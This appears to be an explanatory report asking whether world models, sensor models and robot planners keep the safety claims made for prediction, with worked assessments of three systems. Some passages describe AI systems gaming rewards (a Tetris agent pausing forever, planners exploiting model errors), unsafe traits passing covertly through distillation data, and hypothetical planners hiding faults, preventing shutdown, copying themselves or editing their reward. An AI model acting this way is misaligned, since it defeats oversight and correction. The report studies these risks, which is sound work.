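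The effect also depends on how developers train the student. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustable parameters to a frozen network, but not when they adjusted the whole network. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In their most successful test with wolves and Qwen's standard instructions, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA-style training, although their students could learn a weaker version of the internal shift without it.

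Student models may pick up a topic from their teacher model rather than an attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from one that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. But attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

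Two other results are closer to practical concerns. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe traits can pass through filtered records of AI agents at work. Those records still contained clues, because the biased agent's plans were much shorter and a simple word-based classifier could distinguish them perfectly from the unbiased agent's. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model learned only from its own answers and another model's scores, but it still acquired the scoring model's hidden trait. The researchers detected no transfer when the scoring model came from a different model family.

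These results give no reason to expect that a network trained from random parameters on telescope readings will acquire a preference for cats, since it shares no base with a teacher. The risk is greater if a developer fine-tunes a language model on sensor readings that a related model generated, for example to fill gaps in a log. The dataset would contain only numbers, but some of the patterns in them could come from a model trained on human text.

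### Auditing a dataset

Before claiming that sensor data contains no agents, a developer should ask four questions about it.

1. **Who or what produced the variation?** Physical processes may explain most of a record while people explain the part that matters. A ship's small movements come mainly from wind and waves, but its large turns come mainly from the crew. The audit should also cover whoever is missing, such as crews who switched off their transmitters.
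2. **What were they trying to do?** The developer should look for conflicting aims and for attempts to mislead. Some traders, for instance, place offers that they intend to cancel, to give others a false idea of demand.
3. **Did AI systems produce, select or score any of the data?** Autopilots, trading programs and simulated readings all count. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model may end up predicting another AI system without its developers knowing. If the data includes AI output, they should find out which base model wrote it.
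4. **Does the record include actions that a machine could carry out?** A log of steering commands can become a controller more easily than a log of positions. Recorded rewards or outcomes make it possible to ask for successful actions, even if most of the recorded ones were random.

The table gives likely answers for some common types of data. A real audit would need the history of the particular dataset.

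| Data | Main source of variation | Aims | AI involvement | Executable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather readings | Physical processes | None | Possible in filling gaps | No |
| Online chess games | Players | Winning | Possible through cheating | Yes, moves |
| Order book | Traders and their programs | Profit, sometimes by misleading others | Likely | Yes, orders |
| Battlefield drone telemetry | Pilots, opponents and weather | Finding, pursuing or avoiding others | Depends on the drone | Only if the log includes commands |
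| Records of learning agents | The agents and their tasks | Reward | Yes, by design | Yes |

The answers can change while the data format stays the same. If a shipping company replaces its helmsmen with an autopilot, next year's file will have the same columns as this year's, but a model trained on it will learn to predict a machine instead of people.

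## What changes when the predictor is put inside a planner or a learning agent

A policy that continues recorded behaviour acts roughly as the people or machines in the record did. A planner instead uses a world model to pick the action with the best predicted result, even if nobody in the data acted that way. Developers can also run reinforcement learning inside a world model, so that a policy learns from predicted rather than real experience. In both cases, the complete system has goals and foresight, even if the world model learned only to predict.

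### The planning loop

V-JEPA 2's planner controls a robot arm in six steps:

1. Encode the observation. A network turns the current camera frame and a picture of the goal into representations.
2. Propose actions. The planner draws many random sequences of arm movements.
3. Predict the results. The world model predicts the representation that each sequence would lead to.
4. Score them. The planner measures how far each predicted representation is from that of the goal picture.
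5. Act. The arm carries out only the first movement of the chosen sequence.
6. Update. The camera takes a new frame and the loop starts again. Some other systems also retrain the world model on what happened.

Steps 2 to 4 run several times before the arm moves. V-JEPA 2 uses the cross-entropy method, in which the planner keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them and scores those. After several rounds, it returns the mean of the latest distribution of sequences.

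In general, a planner chooses the action sequence with the highest predicted total score:

(a₁*, …, a_H*) = argmax Σₖ r(ẑₖ), for k = 1 to H

Here ẑₖ is the state that the world model predicts after k actions, r is the score for that state, and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. V-JEPA 2 scores only the last state, and the score is minus that state's distance from the goal.

The goal enters the system in step 4, with the score. Replacing the goal picture gives the system a different goal without retraining the world model. The system has foresight because the planner compares results several steps ahead. Suppose a kitchen appliance stands between the arm and a target 10 cm away. Moving straight ahead brings the arm to 6 cm from the target, where it gets stuck. Going round takes it out to 14 cm before it reaches the target. The world model predicts the results of both routes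 but does not rank them. A planner that looks only one step ahead chooses the straight route, while one that looks far enough ahead goes round.

The planner can also hack the score by finding an action whose result the world model predicts incorrectly. Once the arm moves, the system's output changes its next input. The complete system is designed to steer its future inputs in this way, although prediction training never rewarded the world model for doing so.

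### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and the world model's errors in valuing them follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value, which is about 3.2 on average. With only 10 plans, the highest estimate would be about 1.5. The errors on the chosen plans don't average zero because the planner tends to pick plans that the model overvalues.

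Choosing plans by prediction can still be useful. If the plans' true values also varied with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest predicted value out of 1,000 would have, on average, a predicted value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The prediction would be too high, but the plan would still be much better than one chosen at random.

A longer search does harm when the model judges some plans less accurately than others. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 2 and the model values it correctly. Some unfamiliar plans are worth 0, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. With 10 unfamiliar plans, at least one will look better than the familiar plan about 21% of the time. With 1,000, at least one almost certainly will.

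*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) looked for this effect in publicly released world models by running the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. In one task, which was to get through a door between two rooms, the cross-entropy method tried 300 action sequences per round. Its plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that the plans were improving. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

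In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The failures were hard to detect from the predictions, because the predicted end of a failing plan usually looked as realistic as a real frame. On the door task, the failing plans exploited faulty training data, in which the recorded positions did not match the camera frames.

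*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that a model is exploitable unless its ranking of policies exactly matches the true one, or the policies are all equally good in the model or in reality. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and policies whose probabilities can vary smoothly. It doesn't show that a planner will find a wrongly ranked pair, or that the mistake will be large.

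The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the designer tolerates reversals worth one step's full reward, ε is 1 and the formula becomes H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of up to 1 percentage point is safe for about 11 steps. Making it 100 times more accurate extends this to only 101 steps.

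A planner that exploits errors in the model's predictions can fail even if its score measures exactly what its designers want. A planner can also fail when the predictions are correct but the score doesn't measure what the designers want, as when it covers a gauge.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty, for example by training several world models and lowering a plan's score when their estimates of it differ. Suppose the models give a familiar plan an average score of 2 with a spread of 0.2, and a strange plan an average of 3.2 with a spread of 1. If the penalty is twice the spread, the familiar plan scores higher, at 1.6 to 1.2. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If they all overrate the strange plan by about the same amount, its average is still 3.2 but the spread might be only 0.1. It then scores 3.0 after the penalty, and the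 planner chooses it.

New data can correct a shared mistake if the system tries the plan, records what happens and retrains the model. However, the system has to make the mistake before it can learn from it, and a new search may then find a different error. Collecting new data also conflicts with penalising uncertainty, which keeps the system away from the unfamiliar situations where new data would help most. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that some actions cannot be undone. If an AI copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward function, it may learn that this was bad only when it is too late to reverse it.

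Developers can also restrict the planner's search. Assran and colleagues limited each of V-JEPA 2's planned movements to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data. But when Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data, the planner still lost many of the problems it had already solved. The share it lost fell only from 52% to 37% on the door task and stayed at 16% on a cube-moving task, because the planner had combined ordinary movements into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

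Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to estimate the total movement between two successive states. The planner then lowered the score of any plan whose movements did not match the predicted states. The success rate on the door task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, with almost no extra planning time. The check might still miss a prediction in which the robot moves the right distance but passes through something solid.

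None of these remedies helps if the score itself is wrong.

### Real systems

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these movements did not work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the term "model exploitation" partly to their work.

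MuZero, published in 2020, used a learned model to search through possible moves and mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It was never purely a predictor, because its model learned to predict rewards, results and good moves rather than the next screen.

DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, and all its Minecraft agents did so within 100 million steps. Tests showed that its internal representations depended mostly on the world model's unsupervised objective and less on rewards. So an agent can get most of its knowledge of the world from self-supervised learning and still act to gain a reward.

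Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages:

- A network learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.
- Small networks attached to it learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks.
- Reinforcement learning on imagined play then improved the choice of actions, with the help of another small network that estimated future rewards.

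In hour-long tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A system that imitated the same players, built on a language model that also processes images, made the pickaxe 11% of the time and found no diamonds.

The design kept the predictor largely separate from the goal. Reinforcement learning changed only the small networks that chose actions and estimated future rewards, and left the world model frozen. The world model's predictions depended on the actions but not on the task. Hafner and colleagues also avoided training it on the part of the data with extra successes, which would have made its predictions too optimistic. Its predictions therefore did not appear to favour any outcome of the game, although the complete agent's actions did. The agent also continued to imitate human players to some extent, because training penalised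 it for departing too far from a policy that copied them.

V-JEPA 2 has no learned reward. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. In three reaching tests, the arm came within 4 cm of its target. To move an object, the planner needed two intermediate pictures as well as the final goal, so people supplied part of the plan. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the system took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning with generated video took about four minutes.

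In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) enlarged such a predictor from about 300 million parameters in V-JEPA 2 to 8 billion. They trained it on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. Given only a picture of the final goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%.

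Models with lower prediction error generally planned better, so improving prediction alone can make a planner more capable. At first the link was weak when the arm had to go around an obstacle, and smaller models often beat larger ones. It became much stronger after Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps instead of two from their own outputs. *H-JEPA* (2026) extends the approach with a stack of world models that work over increasingly long timescales.

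### What each use keeps

The table shows whether three of the optimists' claims still hold for the complete system, assuming developers trained the world model on fixed records.

| Use | No looking ahead | No goals of its own | No reward to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast read by a person | Holds, though the person may act on it | Holds, since the person has the goals | Holds, though shortcuts and leaked answers remain |
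| Forecast that triggers a rule | Holds, unless developers train or select for later results | Mostly holds, since the rule has a purpose but does not look for ways to achieve it | Holds, unless something learns to get past the rule |
| Planner | Fails, because it compares later results | Fails, because the score acts as a goal | Fails, because the search can exploit errors in the predictions or the score |
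| Agent trained by reinforcement inside the model | Fails, because training credits actions for later rewards | Fails, and the goal may be hard to read from the network | Fails, for the same reasons as with a planner |

In the last two rows, the claims may still hold for the world model alone, as with Dreamer 4's frozen predictor, but people are affected by what the complete system does.

A simple rule might shut down a pump when the predicted chance of failure passes 5%. Nothing in that system searches for ways to keep the forecast below 5%. The situation changes when a rule checks another AI's plans, as in the guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI. They warn that the estimated chance of harm becomes undefined when a proposed scenario is extremely unlikely. A more capable planner might also search for harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

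### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

Yann LeCun sees the planner's explicit goal as a safety advantage. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for AI that plans with a world model learned from sensory data and is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He was contrasting it with language models, which developers make safer by fine-tuning (talk transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

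He argues that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave, because its training covers only a tiny share of the prompts it might receive. A planner would instead have a specific objective and guardrails, and would apply both whenever it chose an action. It would reject any plan whose predicted result broke a guardrail.

This is an advantage if the objective is easy to state. People can inspect and replace V-JEPA 2's goal picture, but not a motive spread across a language model's parameters. There is also some evidence that guardrails work better when they consider later consequences. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) reports a failure rate of 18.8% in a simulated driving test for a guardrail trained on long-term consequences, compared with 55.6% for a short-sighted one.

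*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that relying more on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrails could stop agents from completing their tasks. Both papers tested language-model agents, so they are only indirect evidence about the systems LeCun wants to build.

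The selection effect also applies to a guardrail based on predictions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If the planner considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. If harmful plans also achieve the objective best, the planner will tend to choose one that got through. LeCun's approach therefore needs guardrails that stay accurate for the unusual plans a search finds, not just for typical ones.

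Someone also has to express the guardrail in terms the system can calculate. A speed limit is easy to write, but "do not hurt anyone" is much harder to apply to a predicted list of numbers. A participant in a forum discussion of LeCun's proposal suggested training a classifier on videos that people had labelled with human feelings. The planner could then use the classifier to score predicted scenes. That would put human judgements back into a system trained on video, but also give the planner another score to exploit.

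### Byrnes's case that such agents become ruthless

Byrnes expects AI that learns from rewards instead of copying people, and that plans with a world model. He thinks its safety problems will be closer to MuZero's than to a language model's, and that by default it would treat people as resources.

The AI's desires would come from its reward function, and Byrnes describes two ways they could go wrong. The function might reward behaviour the programmers did not intend, as when a program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Or the AI might misjudge how much reward a plan would bring. Such systems usually plan using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about a plan unlike anything the AI has tried.

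Byrnes argues that a reward trained on examples of behaviour people consider good or bad can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and he expects the AI to learn the second. He also argues that such a reward works for language models only because developers apply it gently. Optimising a language model too strongly against it tends to produce harmless nonsense, but Byrnes thinks a much better planner would pursue the resulting strange goal competently.

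The failures that Tian and colleagues found look more like the nonsense. Their planners ended up on the wrong side of a wall or dropped a cube far from its target because the world model had predicted the wrong result. A plan based on a wrong prediction usually fails in reality, but an error in the score can lead the planner to choose a harmful plan that works. As world models improve, exploited prediction errors may therefore become less of a problem and exploited scoring errors more of one, which supports Byrnes's concern about rewards.

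His conclusion describes a default, which he does not think is inevitable. He expects programmers to be able to choose an AI's basic drives more directly than evolution chose people's. He also thinks an AI could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, just as a person can sincerely want to be a good friend. He believes human brains get compassion from something like a reward function, so he thinks a suitable one for an AI probably exists.

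Existing systems also differ from the agent he describes. Dreamer 4 plans only within a video game, and a penalty for departing from human play makes it partly imitate people, even though it was trained without text. V-JEPA 2 has no reward, and its planner doesn't learn lasting desires. LeCun could reply that the design should stay that way, with people setting each goal and the system checking every plan.

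That reply works best for narrow tasks. A goal picture covers only what the camera can see, so damage outside the frame doesn't lower the planner's score. To run a factory for a year, the same system would need a much broader score and a much longer planning horizon. The planner could then score higher by hiding faults or preventing a shutdown, unless the score or the guardrails ruled this out. LeCun is more confident than Byrnes that people can write such rules, but a robot that lifts a cup or an agent that plays Minecraft does not test whether they can.

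## Three worked assessments: star brightness, vehicle telemetry and a robot world model

The same data can serve different purposes, so each assessment has to cover a single system in a single use. The three here are of a model that helps estimate the ages of stars, a model that detects car crashes for insurers, and a robot arm that plans with a world model.

Each of the seven claims gets one of four verdicts:

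- Holds: a documented fact about the training, the data or the use supports the claim.
- Fails: a documented fact contradicts it.
- Does not apply: the system lacks what the claim is about, such as written reasoning. This verdict gives no reassurance.
- Untested: the answer depends on what the network has learned, and no published test settles it.

For the first three claims, the verdict covers only what training and use encourage, so it cannot rule out a goal hidden inside the network.

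### Star brightness: EncoTESS

In *EncoTESS*, Van-Lane, Speagle and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 69,345 light curves from 21,507 stars. The TESS space telescope took the readings two minutes apart, watching one sector of the sky for about 27 days at a time. The network also receives 13 facts about each light curve, such as the star's colour and the camera that observed it. It has 92,857 parameters, including those in the part that outputs predictions.

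The network learns to assign high probability to a star's actual brightness at a moment between two minutes and four days away from the readings it uses. Once trained, it turns each light curve into 1,536 numbers, which a second model uses to estimate the star's age. These estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 3.4 for a model that relies on the star's rotation rate.

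1. No looking ahead: holds. The training data is an archive that no prediction can change. The network does use readings from after the moment it predicts, but only to fill a gap in the record.
2. No goals of its own: holds. The loss rewards accurate probabilities and favours no outcome. Predictions for distant moments drift towards the star's usual brightness, but only because that is the best guess once nearby readings stop helping.
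3. No reward to hack: holds, apart from shortcuts. Many of the stars with known ages belong to clusters, so the sector number can give away a star's age. Van-Lane and colleagues call this "cheating", and they tested the age model on sectors whose stars they had kept out of its training.
4. Human concepts: holds for some physical concepts. A small network could recover a star's rotation period from the 1,536 numbers. The middle half of its errors spanned 0.67 days, compared with 2.20 days when it received only the 13 facts. Concepts of value would not help predict a star.
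5. Personas and norms: does not apply, because the data contains no characters or conduct.
6. Readable reasoning: does not apply. The researchers could measure which readings influenced the result most, but not why. In one light curve, most of a flare pushed the main component of the result one way and the tip of the flare pushed it the other way.
7. Imitation of human behaviour: does not apply, because a star's brightness is not behaviour.

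The third verdict also needs caution because, for 2,430 stars with planets, the network's age estimates were no better than those from a model that received only basic facts about each star and two summary figures for its brightness. A reasonable age estimate therefore doesn't show that the network derived the age from the pattern of the light curve.

A larger star model such as Astromer 2 would probably get the same verdicts, because it also learns from recorded brightness. Astromer 2 has 5.4 million parameters, according to *StarEmbed* (2025).

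Retraining could change the first and third verdicts. Van-Lane and colleagues suggest keeping the model "live" by training it further whenever TESS observes a new sector. The estimated ages might then influence which stars astronomers observe next. For example, if the average loss is 0.5 on quiet stars and 1.5 on active ones, and the data contains equal numbers of each, the overall average is 1.0. If astronomers used the estimates to choose targets, and quiet stars came to make up 80% of the data, the average would fall to 0.7 even though the model predicted no star any better. If they also ran several live models and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would favour models whose estimates led them to observe stars that are easy to predict.

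### Vehicle telemetry: Foundation CAN LM

A car's electronic parts exchange messages over an internal network called the Controller Area Network, or CAN. In *Foundation CAN LM*, Esashi, Lertpongrujikorn and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 50 million parameters on such messages from nine days of driving by roughly 10,000 vehicles, or about 19 billion tokens. Each second provides 44 values, including speed, braking, gear, collision warnings and whether the doors are open.

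The model receives ten seconds of driving at a time. Training selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of those, and scores the model's guesses with cross-entropy loss. Although the "LM" in the name stands for language model, the vocabulary of about 1,420 tokens contains only sensor values and markers, not ordinary text.

Esashi and colleagues then trained the model further for two insurance tasks, detecting a collision and identifying which of eight parts of the car was hit. When the data contained 100 ordinary sequences for every collision, the model's F1 score was 54.2%. A simple statistical model with inputs chosen by insurance experts scored 65.3%.

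The claim of no looking ahead holds, because the logs are fixed and the loss scores each hidden value separately.

The claim that the model has no goals also holds, since nothing in its training rewards it for causing a collision. But the collision detector overstates the chance of one. Because collisions are rare, the researchers gave errors on them extra weight, which inflates the output just as extra weight on dips in a star's brightness would. If such errors counted 100 times as much, the best output for a 1% chance of a collision would be about 0.50. An insurer who read this as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

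The model has no reward to hack by tampering, but whether it relies on shortcuts is untested. The researchers identified collisions by matching insurance records, GPS traces and police reports. A minor crash that nobody reported would presumably count as no collision, so the model could score well by learning which crashes people report.

Whether the model shares human concepts is untested. Engineers chose and named signals such as "brake", so the inputs are human categories, but this doesn't show that the network's internal representations are too. Esashi and colleagues report that related signals, such as speed and acceleration, formed clusters inside the network, but they could not publish the pictures for commercial reasons. They don't report probing the network for anything the signals measure less directly, such as whether a driver is tired.

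The remaining claims do not apply to this use. The signals can show hard braking but not whether it was careless or sensible, and the model writes no reasoning. Some signals record human behaviour, but the model outputs a label for an insurer, not an action.

That last assessment would change if a developer hid the next second's braking value and used the model's prediction to control the brakes. The imitation claim would then apply, but it would probably fail. Drivers brake because of what they see, and collision warnings are the only signal named in the paper that would reflect an obstacle ahead. The model could learn how drivers usually brake at a given speed without being able to detect a child in the road. Readings once a second are also too infrequent, since a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres between them.

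*Self-supervised Pretraining for Integrated Prediction and Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that plans a car's path. Its developers recorded 3.1 million segments of expert driving in Chongqing and Shanghai and measured how often the best planned path would lead to a collision. For such a system, the imitation claim at least rests on suitable data, though a low collision rate would not prove that the car drives as a person would.

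### A robot world model: RoboJEPA

RoboJEPA, the robot world model from Zholus and colleagues, learned from 23 public datasets containing about 2.9 million recorded episodes. Its largest version has 8 billion parameters. Like V-JEPA 2, it learns to predict the representation of the next camera frame after a given action.

People chose many of the recorded actions by remote control, but in some recordings the robots followed automatic policies. One of the datasets is called Language-Table, but RoboJEPA receives no words.

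The researchers use the model to control real robot arms by combining it with a planner like V-JEPA 2's and supplying a single picture of the goal. The planner changes several verdicts, so the table assesses the predictor both alone and with the planner.

| Claim | Predictor alone | With the planner and robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | Holds, because the targets come from recorded video | Fails, because the planner compares later results |
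| No goals of its own | Holds | Fails, because the picture sets a goal |
| No reward to hack | Holds, apart from shortcuts | Fails, because the search can exploit prediction errors |
| Human concepts | Holds for some actions and objects, untested for values | The same |
| Personas and norms | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Readable reasoning | Does not apply, though people can turn predictions into video | The same |
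| Imitation of human behaviour | Does not apply, because it predicts what follows an action | Fails, because the planner tries random actions and keeps those with the best scores |

The planner's score can be wrong, as it was in V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA's predecessor. Assran and colleagues plotted the score for different movements in a reaching task and found that it was best at about 5 cm, although the correct movement was 10 cm. The arm could still reach its target because the planner made a new plan after every movement. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model had trouble working out the direction of a movement when the robot's base was out of view.

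RoboJEPA makes one prediction instead of assigning probabilities to several possible outcomes. If a cup might fall either left or right, the prediction doesn't directly indicate to the planner that the result is uncertain.

The evidence about human concepts is also indirect, because it comes mainly from V-JEPA 2, while RoboJEPA uses a newer version of that system's video network. Assran and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from V-JEPA 2's representations, what someone in a kitchen would do one second later. Its five best guesses, out of 3,568 possible actions, included the correct one 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. This suggests that the representations distinguish actions that people have names for, but the experiment doesn't test for a concept of harm.

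Better behaviour from the robot is not evidence of imitation either. The robot kept its gripper closed after picking something up only when the world model had at least 2 billion parameters. With smaller models, it often dropped the object. The human operators presumably kept the gripper closed too, but the planner does so because the larger models predict more accurately what will happen if it opens.

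Adding text changes the verdict on human concepts the most. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes a robot model that predicts what the scene should look like after a task and then works out the movements. It takes written instructions, and it correctly identified objects by name, colour, shape or position in at least 90% of trials. In some demonstrations, it followed an instruction that conflicted with what it had already started doing. Following instructions is useful for controlling a robot, but following every instruction doesn't show that a system has standards of its own.

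If someone gave RoboJEPA's planner written goals instead of pictures, the first three claims would still fail, for the same reasons as before.

### Models trained on battlefield data

Several programmes give AI developers access to recordings from the war in Ukraine. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* announces a secure environment for training and testing military AI, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence set up with the US company Palantir. Its first purpose was to develop ways to detect and intercept drones and other aerial threats without human control, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* says the datasets show aerial targets in different weather, at different times of day and through different sensors.

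A second Ukrainian platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds camera and infrared images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that developers use the images to train models to recognise and classify such objects.

Other programmes have published less. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry claims that more than 40 organisations have joined its own combat data platform, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

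An outsider can assess only some of the seven claims for these programmes. Ukraine's defence minister said the data included "millions of annotated images", according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. If people labelled the images and the models learn those labels, the training is not self-supervised, and arguments from self-supervised prediction don't apply to it. The claims about personas, readable reasoning and imitation don't apply to a model that only recognises objects.

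The human-concepts claim can be partly assessed, because people chose categories such as "tank", but published accuracy figures don't settle it. The ministry says that systems trained on the Avengers data help identify about 70% of enemy targets, a figure that leaves out false alarms. Suppose a model classifies 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military. If it detects 70% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 700 military vehicles and 1,980 civilian ones.

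The first three claims depend on how developers retrain the models and what the models control. The Straits Times reports that the datasets are constantly updated. If a model learns to find tanks under one kind of camouflage, the enemy may change the camouflage, and the next images will then depend partly on the model's success.

Programmes can also use the data differently. Britain is considering the Avengers data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*), and a person could still make the final decision in such a system. The Ukrainian ministry also wants to improve autonomous interceptor drones, where a model's output may direct the drone itself.

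Independent testing would be difficult because the data must stay inside Ukraine's protected system, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on the 5 million frames, but outsiders can't look for shortcuts in the data or check the published results.

### The three systems beside a text assistant

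The text assistant in this table is a language model that developers have also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Claim | Text assistant | EncoTESS | Foundation CAN LM | RoboJEPA with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | Fails, because rewards cover whole responses | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| No goals of its own | Fails in the coin-flip test | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| No reward to hack | Fails | Holds, apart from shortcuts | Holds for tampering, untested for shortcuts | Fails |
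| Human concepts | Holds for many, though they may not guide its actions | Holds for some physical concepts | Untested | Holds for some actions and objects |
| Personas and norms | Holds, but text supplies villains too | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Readable reasoning | Holds in part, and less for GPT-6 Astra | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Imitation of human behaviour | Holds in part, but rewards can weaken it | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails |

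The reasons for optimism that come from the prediction objective still apply to EncoTESS, the star model, but few of those that come from human data do. Many of the prediction-based reasons no longer apply to the text assistant, though some of the reasons based on human data still do. Few reasons of either kind apply to RoboJEPA with its planner.

The table does not rank the systems by danger. A slow robot arm that moves cups could do far less harm than a text assistant with access to a company's computers, even though four of the claims fail for the arm.

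### How to recognise a poor assessment

A poor assessment may use the behaviour of text models as evidence about a different kind of system. For example, someone might argue that Foundation CAN LM will treat drivers fairly because chatbots give sensible answers about fairness. Chatbots learned to give those answers from text that the vehicle model was never trained on.

An assessment can also mislead by not saying how the model is used. "RoboJEPA has no goals" is a fair description of the predictor but not of the robot arm with its planner. A reviewer should check that the assessment says who or what acts on the model's output and whether anyone retrains the model on the results. Without this information, the first three verdicts could change once someone uses the model.

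Assessors sometimes mark a claim as holding when nobody has tested it. An assessor might write that Foundation CAN LM shares human concepts because its signals formed sensible clusters, even though nobody outside the project can see those clusters. A reviewer can ask which test the system could have failed and what the result was. If the assessor has no answer, the verdict should be "untested".

Adding up the verdicts can hide the same mistake. EncoTESS fails none of the seven claims outright, but three do not apply to it. A score of seven out of seven would wrongly imply that it has a good character, readable reasoning and human-like behaviour.
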